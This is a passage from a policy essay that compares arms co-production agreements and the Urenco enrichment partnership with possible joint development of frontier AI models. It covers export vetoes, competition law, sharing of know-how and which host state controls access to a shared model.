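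### Three or more laboratories

Microsoft was mainly an investor and supplier when it made its first agreement with OpenAI, whereas laboratories that trained a model together would be competitors from the start. Every promise between two of them would also affect the rest. OpenAI's promise to Microsoft, for example, determined what OpenAI could build with Amazon, and the engineers had to design a product around that promise. Three laboratories would have three such relationships to keep consistent, and six would have fifteen.

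Competition law would limit what competing laboratories could agree. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control. That decision would be little help to competing laboratories, which would face the law on agreements between rivals. American and European law both allow joint research in principle. In the United States, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition, and companies that notify the authorities of a joint research venture face ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust case.

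The European Union has a more specific rule, which automatically exempts joint research between competitors if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 per cent and they meet certain conditions. Four small European laboratories of the kind in the Airbus plan would probably qualify, but the three leading American ones almost certainly would not. Companies above 25 per cent can still cooperate legally, but they must be able to show that consumers benefit enough to justify the agreement.

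The rules on customers would be the most exposed to competition law. France and Germany are making foreign policy when they agree on which countries may buy a missile. If three competing laboratories agreed on which customers each might serve, or agreed not to serve a particular one, a regulator could see a cartel or a boycott, even if their reason was safety. An export veto like the Typhoon programme's would therefore be much riskier for companies than for states. Laboratories could reduce the risk by letting each partner sell the joint model to anyone on its own terms, but the most permissive partner's terms would then determine who could get it. Alternatively, a government could make the rule. American law also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow one can cite it as a defence against competition claims.

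European law also affects access to know-how. To qualify for the exemption, all the partners must have full access to the final results. If they plan to use the results separately, each must also get any of the others' background knowledge that it cannot do without, although it may have to pay for it. This is close to the SeaSparrow rule, except that the supplier doesn't make the final decision. The partners also don't qualify if they forbid one another to do their own research in the field after the project ends. A computing limit like the one OpenAI imposed on Microsoft might be hard to defend among three rivals, since it would restrict such research.

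This leaves laboratories with a difficult choice over their methods. If engineers from every laboratory work on the main training run, each laboratory gives its best techniques to its competitors. If one laboratory runs it and the others contribute data and chips, the others learn little and have to trust the leader, as Airbus would have had to trust Dassault. They could also put the work in a separate company with its own staff, who would be barred from returning to their old employers for a year or two. Even this would protect only the methods the laboratories kept out of it. Microsoft and OpenAI avoided much of the problem because for years only one of them was trying to build the best model.

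The Microsoft and OpenAI announcements do not cover who is responsible for misuse. When two companies share a model, it is fairly natural for each to be responsible for its own customers, because it can see their requests and cut them off. But if a model's safeguards fail everywhere at once, the fault may lie with whoever trained it. If three laboratories trained it together, each could blame the others' data or training decisions, and nobody could reliably trace a dangerous ability to one contribution. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name counts as its provider. Three laboratories selling the joint model under three brands would probably each have a provider's duties, so they would need a contract to divide the costs.

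The laboratories would also need to share information about misuse. Suppose one laboratory blocks a customer who is trying to write malware, and the customer then opens an account with another. The second laboratory will not know about the first attempt unless the first laboratory warns it. Competition law allows this as long as the laboratories share evidence of attacks but not prices or sales plans, and each decides for itself whom to block.

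## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict

Arms partners have argued about refusing customers since the 1970s, but laboratories that share a model have hardly any precedents for it. The table compares the main arms cases. All but two rows concern sales. The exceptions are the limit on how Ukraine could use a missile and Dassault's refusal to hand over know-how.

| Case | Written rule | What gave the rule or refusal its force | Trigger | How long it lasted | What ended it | What the partners did next |
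|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German parts for French products | National licences; a 20 per cent rule from 2019 | French products needed the parts | Less predictable German policy after 2013 | Over a year for some licences | The 2019 rule, in part | Some French firms designed "German-free" products |
| Typhoon for Saudi Arabia | Promise not to hinder partners' sales | Germany makes the centre fuselage | Yemen war, murder of Jamal Khashoggi | Just over five years | Saudi Typhoons shot down missiles fired at Israel | Britain lobbied Berlin and kept supporting the older aircraft |
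| Typhoon for Turkey | Promise not to hinder partners' sales | Germany makes the centre fuselage | Turkey's tension with Greece | About 20 months | A new German government | Britain sold Turkey 20 aircraft |
| F-35 for Turkey | No power to expel a partner, according to Turkey | American control of deliveries and training | Turkey's Russian air-defence system | Since 2019 | Nothing yet; Trump announced a deal in December 2026 | They replaced Turkish suppliers |
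| F-35 parts for Israel | Changes need every partner's agreement | Dutch control of a warehouse; Britain had no such control | War in Gaza | Dutch ban since February 2024 | Nothing yet | Both states stayed in the programme |
| SCALP missile for Egypt | American consent to re-export | One American component | Not public | Not public | Not public | France wanted a substitute component |
| Storm Shadow strikes on Russia | Ukraine's promise to fire only within its own territory | Probably American components and data | Probably fear of Russian retaliation | About six months in 2024 | Biden approved strikes with American missiles | Ukraine fired; Washington later restricted use again |
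| Franco-German-Spanish fighter | Equal thirds; companies keep background knowledge | Dassault's experience of building fighters alone | German demands for know-how, dispute over leadership | 2021 to 2026, with a truce | The end of the joint fighter | Airbus and Dassault planned separate aircraft |
| British-Italian-Japanese fighter | Support for partners' sales, talks over "concerns" | National licences | No refusal yet | – | – | – |

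### Limits of the evidence

The nine rows are not nine independent tests, because Germany was the refusing state in three of them and the United States in another three. A pattern that fits all six could reflect German coalition politics or American export law and have little to do with joint programmes.

Most of the cases also went wrong in public. Few of the collaborations that Britain's National Audit Office counted in the late 1990s made headlines. Hunter and colleagues studied one of the quieter successes, the SM-3 Block IIA, a missile interceptor that the United States and Japan developed by dividing it into components that each could design separately. A wider study might find that partners usually settle objections before anyone has to refuse. When Hunter and colleagues surveyed people who knew their six programmes, even these insiders disagreed about what had driven the projects,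 in particular how much military need had mattered compared with diplomacy, or advanced technology compared with cost.

The main memoranda are also unpublished, so what looks like a broken promise may be the use of a clause that the public does not know about. For all these reasons, one clear counterexample deserves more weight than another case that fits the pattern.

### How a model differs from a fighter

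Weights carry most of a model's capability and cost almost nothing to copy, so a state that has handed them over has little left to withhold, except perhaps the next model. Germany, by contrast, still has leverage over Saudi Arabia's Typhoons through spare parts. A supplier that hosts the model has far more power than any arms exporter, because it can cut off every user within minutes. Under Germany's embargo, 72 Saudi Typhoons kept flying.

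Models also age much faster than weapons. Amazon began selling OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 before the end of June. Suppose an air force flies a fighter for 30 years, and a company uses a model for six months before a better one replaces it. Germany's five-year refusal then took up a sixth of the fighter's life, which is equivalent to one month for the model. By the same measure, the 18 days for which the American government restricted two Anthropic models in June were equivalent to a three-year refusal of a fighter. The comparison overstates the harm, since most users could switch to an older model the same day. But the consultation periods in arms agreements are still too long for AI. The two months that France, Germany and Spain allow for objections would take up a third of the model's life.

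As a model ages, its commercial value falls sooner than its danger does. A model that could help an attacker in June can still do so in December, although defenders may have better tools by then. A government that refuses access for safety reasons may therefore want the refusal to outlast the customer's interest in the model.

The number of decisions also differs. The Typhoon partners have sold the aircraft to six outside countries in more than 20 years, and ministers could argue about each buyer. Users of a popular model send it so many requests that no committee could approve them one by one. Partners would have to set rules, for example by country, type of customer or kind of request, and leave software to apply them. A mistake in one rule would affect thousands of users at once, but the partners could correct it overnight.

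### Inputs matter more than votes

In most joint programmes, a partner with a vote also makes a part, so it is hard to tell whether the vote or the part gave it power. A few cases separate the two. Germany had promised not to hinder Typhoon sales but was able to stop two because it made the centre fuselage. The United States had no seat in the Franco-British missile project but still held up a sale to Egypt over one component. Turkey was a full partner in the F-35 and made some of its centre fuselages, but another supplier made most of them, so the United States could exclude Turkey and buy elsewhere.

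Britain's position in the F-35 programme contradicts the simplest version of this pattern. Britain was the only maker of many components but could not keep them from Israel once they entered the shared pool, whereas the Netherlands could stop shipments to Israel from a warehouse on its territory. An essential part therefore gives its maker power over a user only if the maker can withhold it from that user without cutting off the others.

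A member can block a joint decision with its vote alone, even if it controls no special component. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes accusations that Russia blocked updates to the control lists. Even if it did, the other members could still control the goods under their own laws.

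For a frontier model, control of inputs should matter even more as long as users depend on hosted access. The decisive input is then the data centre. Members that contributed only money, training data or researchers are in Britain's position in the F-35 pool. A chip supplier is in a slightly stronger position because it can refuse to deliver more chips. Once several members hold the weights and have their own chips, none of them can stop another from serving a customer, so the most permissive member decides who gets the model.

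### Domestic politics explains only part of a refusal

Domestic politics only partly explains why governments refuse exports and later allow them. Of the German cases, the Turkish Typhoon sale fits this explanation best, because the approval followed a change of government. The Saudi sale fits less well, because the same government that had been refusing it changed its mind once the Saudi air force had become useful to Israel. American policy on F-35s for Turkey has depended on Congress and on who was president, but the original dispute was about Russian radars.

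Almost every refusal in the table with a known cause followed an event abroad, such as a war, a murder or an arms purchase. Domestic institutions seem to determine whether a government acts on such an event. Dutch campaigners won a court order against the F-35 deliveries, while British judges left the same question to ministers. Refusals ended when the customer became more useful or the government changed, except in two cases where they continue.

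The domestic effects of a refusal should matter more for AI than they did for weapons. German industry lost money over the Saudi embargo, but German citizens did not lose access to anything they used. The June restrictions cut off Americans too, which gave their government a strong reason to settle quickly. The triggers for a refusal will probably differ as well. A government rarely sees what an individual foreign user does with a model, so it is more likely to react to a cyberattack or a widely shared jailbreak than to the conduct of a named customer.

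### The partner that could manage alone

Dassault refused to share its background knowledge in the joint fighter and proceeded alone, as Chatham House notes it had in the 1980s. The United States made a similar choice with MEADS, a joint air-defence system with Germany and Italy. After paying for development, it decided to upgrade its own Patriot missiles instead of buying MEADS. Hunter and colleagues conclude that a joint project meant to compete with a partner's existing weapon will face constant opposition in that partner's country, because the national alternative is always available.

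Few partners can manage alone, however. RUSI's *FCAS*, a commentary by two defence researchers, describes France as able to develop a fighter but short of money, and Germany as having money but too little experience. That should have made them good partners, and they had agreed that France would lead the fighter and Germany the tank, the kind of trade that Hunter and colleagues recommend for allies that cooperate often. But RUSI argues that Germany had accepted compromises on the fighter partly to protect its tank industry, which has since grown so fast that it no longer needs protection. Meanwhile, Germany's aircraft industry, which is mostly in Bavaria, has gained influence through the Christian Social Union, the Bavarian party in Friedrich Merz's government.

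Strong companies do sometimes share. Safran and MTU agreed on the engine of the same fighter. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, brought together three competitors, OHB, Thales Alenia Space and Airbus, each of which suspected the others of seeking its know-how. Zanardi and Le Roy, in *Delays Surrounding the Aircraft of the Future*, cite research that credits the European Space Agency with easing this distrust by collecting the technical information itself and setting clear limits to each company's responsibilities. Zanardi and Le Roy think the fighter needed such a neutral coordinator. A coordinator might have reduced the suspicion, but Dassault also wanted to lead, and a coordinator could not have given it the lead without taking something from Airbus.

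A frontier laboratory has at least as much reason as Dassault to protect its methods. An engineer who learns which training experiments failed can use that information the following week, without a factory. But methods lose value quickly, so a laboratory could share last year's without losing much. OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to its research when it needed Microsoft's money and computers, then bargained for more freedom as other suppliers became available. The know-how a laboratory will share therefore probably depends on whether it can get what it needs elsewhere.

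### Replacing a supplier that refuses

French companies have designed products without German parts, and France wanted a substitute for the American component in its cruise missile. Hunter and colleagues describe a less well-known example, in which the European members of a NATO surveillance drone programme developed their own ground station. It was no cheaper or more advanced than the American one, but it avoided possible American restrictions on technology. All of these are separate components that an engineer can replace without redesigning the whole system.

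Partners seem much less willing to replace each other. Nobody is known to have looked for another maker of the Typhoon's centre fuselage, even though the German government said its partners had a right to do so. Britain waited more than five years for the Saudi release, yet it is now open to Germany joining its next fighter programme. RUSI warns that German membership could rule out Saudi Arabia as a partner. After the joint fighter failed, Germany considered relying more heavily on the United States. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, was considering more F-35s as a "bridge", as well as joining another programme or having Airbus lead a national one. Germany knew what had happened to Turkey, but no European aircraft offered the same capabilities in time.

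Customers of a hosted model can replace it far more easily. But after they switch companies, the same state may still be able to refuse them access. A Dutch hospital that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still have depended on the US Commerce Department. It could reduce that dependence by running downloaded weights on its own machines or by using a non-American host. The most capable models and the chips that run them may have no adequate replacement for years.

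### Who interprets the exceptions

Germany promised not to prevent Typhoon sales, but the promise held only as far as German licensing decisions allowed. Germany also applied its own reading of the 20 per cent rule to spare parts. In both cases, the government that controlled the parts decided what the rule meant.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The best-known vague exception, for "direct interests or national security" in the agreement between France, Germany, Spain and now Britain, has hardly been tested, and no government is publicly known to have blocked a sale by citing it. Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme also suggests that a dominant partner can exclude another without relying on an exception.

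A security exception would cover much more in an AI agreement than in an arms agreement. It would be hard to argue that selling a Typhoon to Austria threatens German security, but almost any frontier model can help find weaknesses in software, so a host could plausibly call almost any access a security matter. The problem is worse because models are replaced quickly, and an ally that wins the argument after four months gets access to a model that others have already replaced. Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with a similar problem by removing AGI from several of their terms and using fixed dates instead.

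### Urenco as a check

Urenco, the British-Dutch-German uranium enrichment company, is in some ways a closer analogy for a hosted model than a fighter is, because it sells a service and keeps the technology. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with a higher share of one isotope than occurs naturally. Urenco raises that share in fast-spinning machines called gas centrifuges. Its customers receive the enriched uranium but not the centrifuges, which could also produce material for nuclear weapons.

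The three governments signed a treaty at Almelo, in the Netherlands, in March 1970, and the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) contains the text. A joint committee with one representative from each state decides on exports of equipment and material, licences and transfers of know-how outside the three countries. All its decisions must be unanimous. The governments also promised not to use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A state that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint company, which has four months to accept.

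West Germany's 1975 agreement to help Brazil build a nuclear industry tested these rules, because Brazil wanted Urenco's centrifuge technology. According to *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021), Britain and above all the Netherlands vetoed the transfer. West Germany instead gave Brazil its own experimental enrichment process, which the Almelo treaty did not cover. More than 40 years later, nobody had shown that the process was commercially viable, and Brazil had only one reactor from the deal.

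The Netherlands also objected to selling Brazil enriched uranium, because Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and might extract plutonium from the used fuel. Britain was satisfied sooner. The energy secretary, Tony Benn, told the Commons in March 1978 that there was "no need for a veto" (Hansard, 1978). The CIA's *Nuclear Fuel Safeguards* (1978) reported that the Dutch parliament had just approved a larger plant at Almelo, but wanted a new safeguards agreement before the company supplied Brazil. Brazil had already accepted in January that any plutonium extracted from the fuel would be stored under international rules, or under rules agreed with the three governments (Hansard, *Brazil uranium supplies*). The Dutch and Brazilian governments completed the arrangement that September by exchanging notes, published in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1978).

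The veto on technology is the best evidence that votes can matter as much as inputs. West German engineers knew how to build centrifuges, but their government was held back mainly by its promise to exploit them only through the partnership. The uranium case is less clear, because the Netherlands had both a vote and a plant. The United States, an outside supplier, also influenced the Dutch position. Bandarra writes that the Almelo plant needed American fuel and that the Dutch feared American retaliation if they supplied Brazil.

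Sharing know-how was easier than in the European fighter programme, probably because all three states had made progress with centrifuges and none could claim to have fully developed them alone. Today a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company, owns the technology. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, explain that Urenco owns half of the firm and a French competitor owns the other half. Both run their enrichment plants as "black boxes", with access to the technology inside limited to a few people who need it for safety or construction. Urenco's *Governance* adds that European competition officials made the two owners promise to keep competing in selling enrichment. Competing laboratories could copy this arrangement by giving a joint firm custody of the model and each selling access to it separately.

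Urenco sets two other useful precedents for AI. The company must try to fill every order from customers in its three member countries, and must fill it if the customer's government or companies in that country cover any shortfall in the cost of extra capacity. None of the AI proposals gives its members such a clear right to be served. Urenco's governments also signed a treaty with the United States before the company built a plant in New Mexico, so the host accepted the partnership's conditions in advance. Such conditions would be harder to enforce for an AI model, because ordinary AI chips leave the weights exposed to the host, whereas a centrifuge can run while its design stays hidden.

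Even Urenco lost some of its secrets when the engineer A. Q. Khan stole Dutch centrifuge know-how in the 1970s. Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used it in secret nuclear programmes. They still needed years to build the machines, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would need only chips to run the model.

Urenco's Almelo rules let a member take a dispute to arbitrators whose decision is final, unless another member objects on security grounds, an exception as vague as any in the arms agreements. The governments have also been reluctant to give outside investors much power. When all the shareholders considered selling in 2013, the Netherlands wanted governments to keep the right to approve owners and even strip them of their votes. The other sellers warned that buyers would not accept this. The British and Dutch states still own a third of Urenco each, and two German energy companies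 share the remaining third. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) relays a German press report that the German government now wants to buy the companies' third for €4 billion. If an AI project sold shares worldwide, as Nick Bostrom proposes, its host government would probably separate ownership from control in the same way.

### What to expect from the AI designs

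If the United States hosts the joint model that MacAskill or Belfield proposes, it will in practice decide which outsiders can use it, whatever the voting rules. This prediction would be wrong if Washington lost a vote and then kept serving a customer it had wanted to cut off. MacAskill's plan has a better chance of giving votes some force, because its members would promise not to train large models elsewhere, much as Urenco's members promised not to exploit centrifuges alone. Under the Airbus plan, where each country runs its own copy, one member probably could not stop another from supplying an outsider. If a member did so without making threats over chips or money, that would count against this prediction.

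A cut-off that spares the host's own citizens should last longer than one that does not. The June restrictions lasted 18 days. If American companies learn to verify their users' nationality and Washington then restricts only foreigners, allies should expect a longer wait than that. If a foreign-only restriction ended within three weeks, without concessions from allies or the company, that would be evidence that inconvenience to Americans mattered less than it seemed to in June. One comparison would not settle the question, because the reasons for the two restrictions would differ.

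A leading laboratory will probably offer partners access to its models well before it offers its current training methods. This prediction would be wrong if a company with enough money and chips of its own opened its latest methods to weaker partners. Partners that can supply scarce computing power may get access to more than the models, as Microsoft did. Laboratories of similar strength, such as those in the Airbus plan, should find sharing easier at first. If one of them pulls ahead, it will probably ask to lead the project or start withholding its methods. Leicht's project would avoid this problem by buying the companies, but it could still lose their researchers.

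After another cut-off, many customers will sign up with a second model company within months, but most governments will still depend on American chips several years later. This prediction is wrong if customers mostly stay with one supplier, or if governments move important systems to non-American chips within a year or two. An earlier test in the arms trade may come in 2027, if Germany decides then whether to join the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme. If the founders make Germany the only supplier of an essential section, without stronger limits on its right to refuse exports, they will be repeating the Typhoon arrangement knowing how it worked.

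Finally, if an ally signs an access agreement with a security exception that only the host can interpret, their first serious dispute will probably be about that exception, and the host will win it. This prediction would be wrong if an ally regained access through an outside panel while the model was still current. The Microsoft-OpenAI contract should provide evidence sooner than any treaty. If the pattern holds and the October 2025 condition on models developed after AGI still applies, the companies are more likely to argue over that condition's undefined "safety guardrails" than over the licence's fixed end date.
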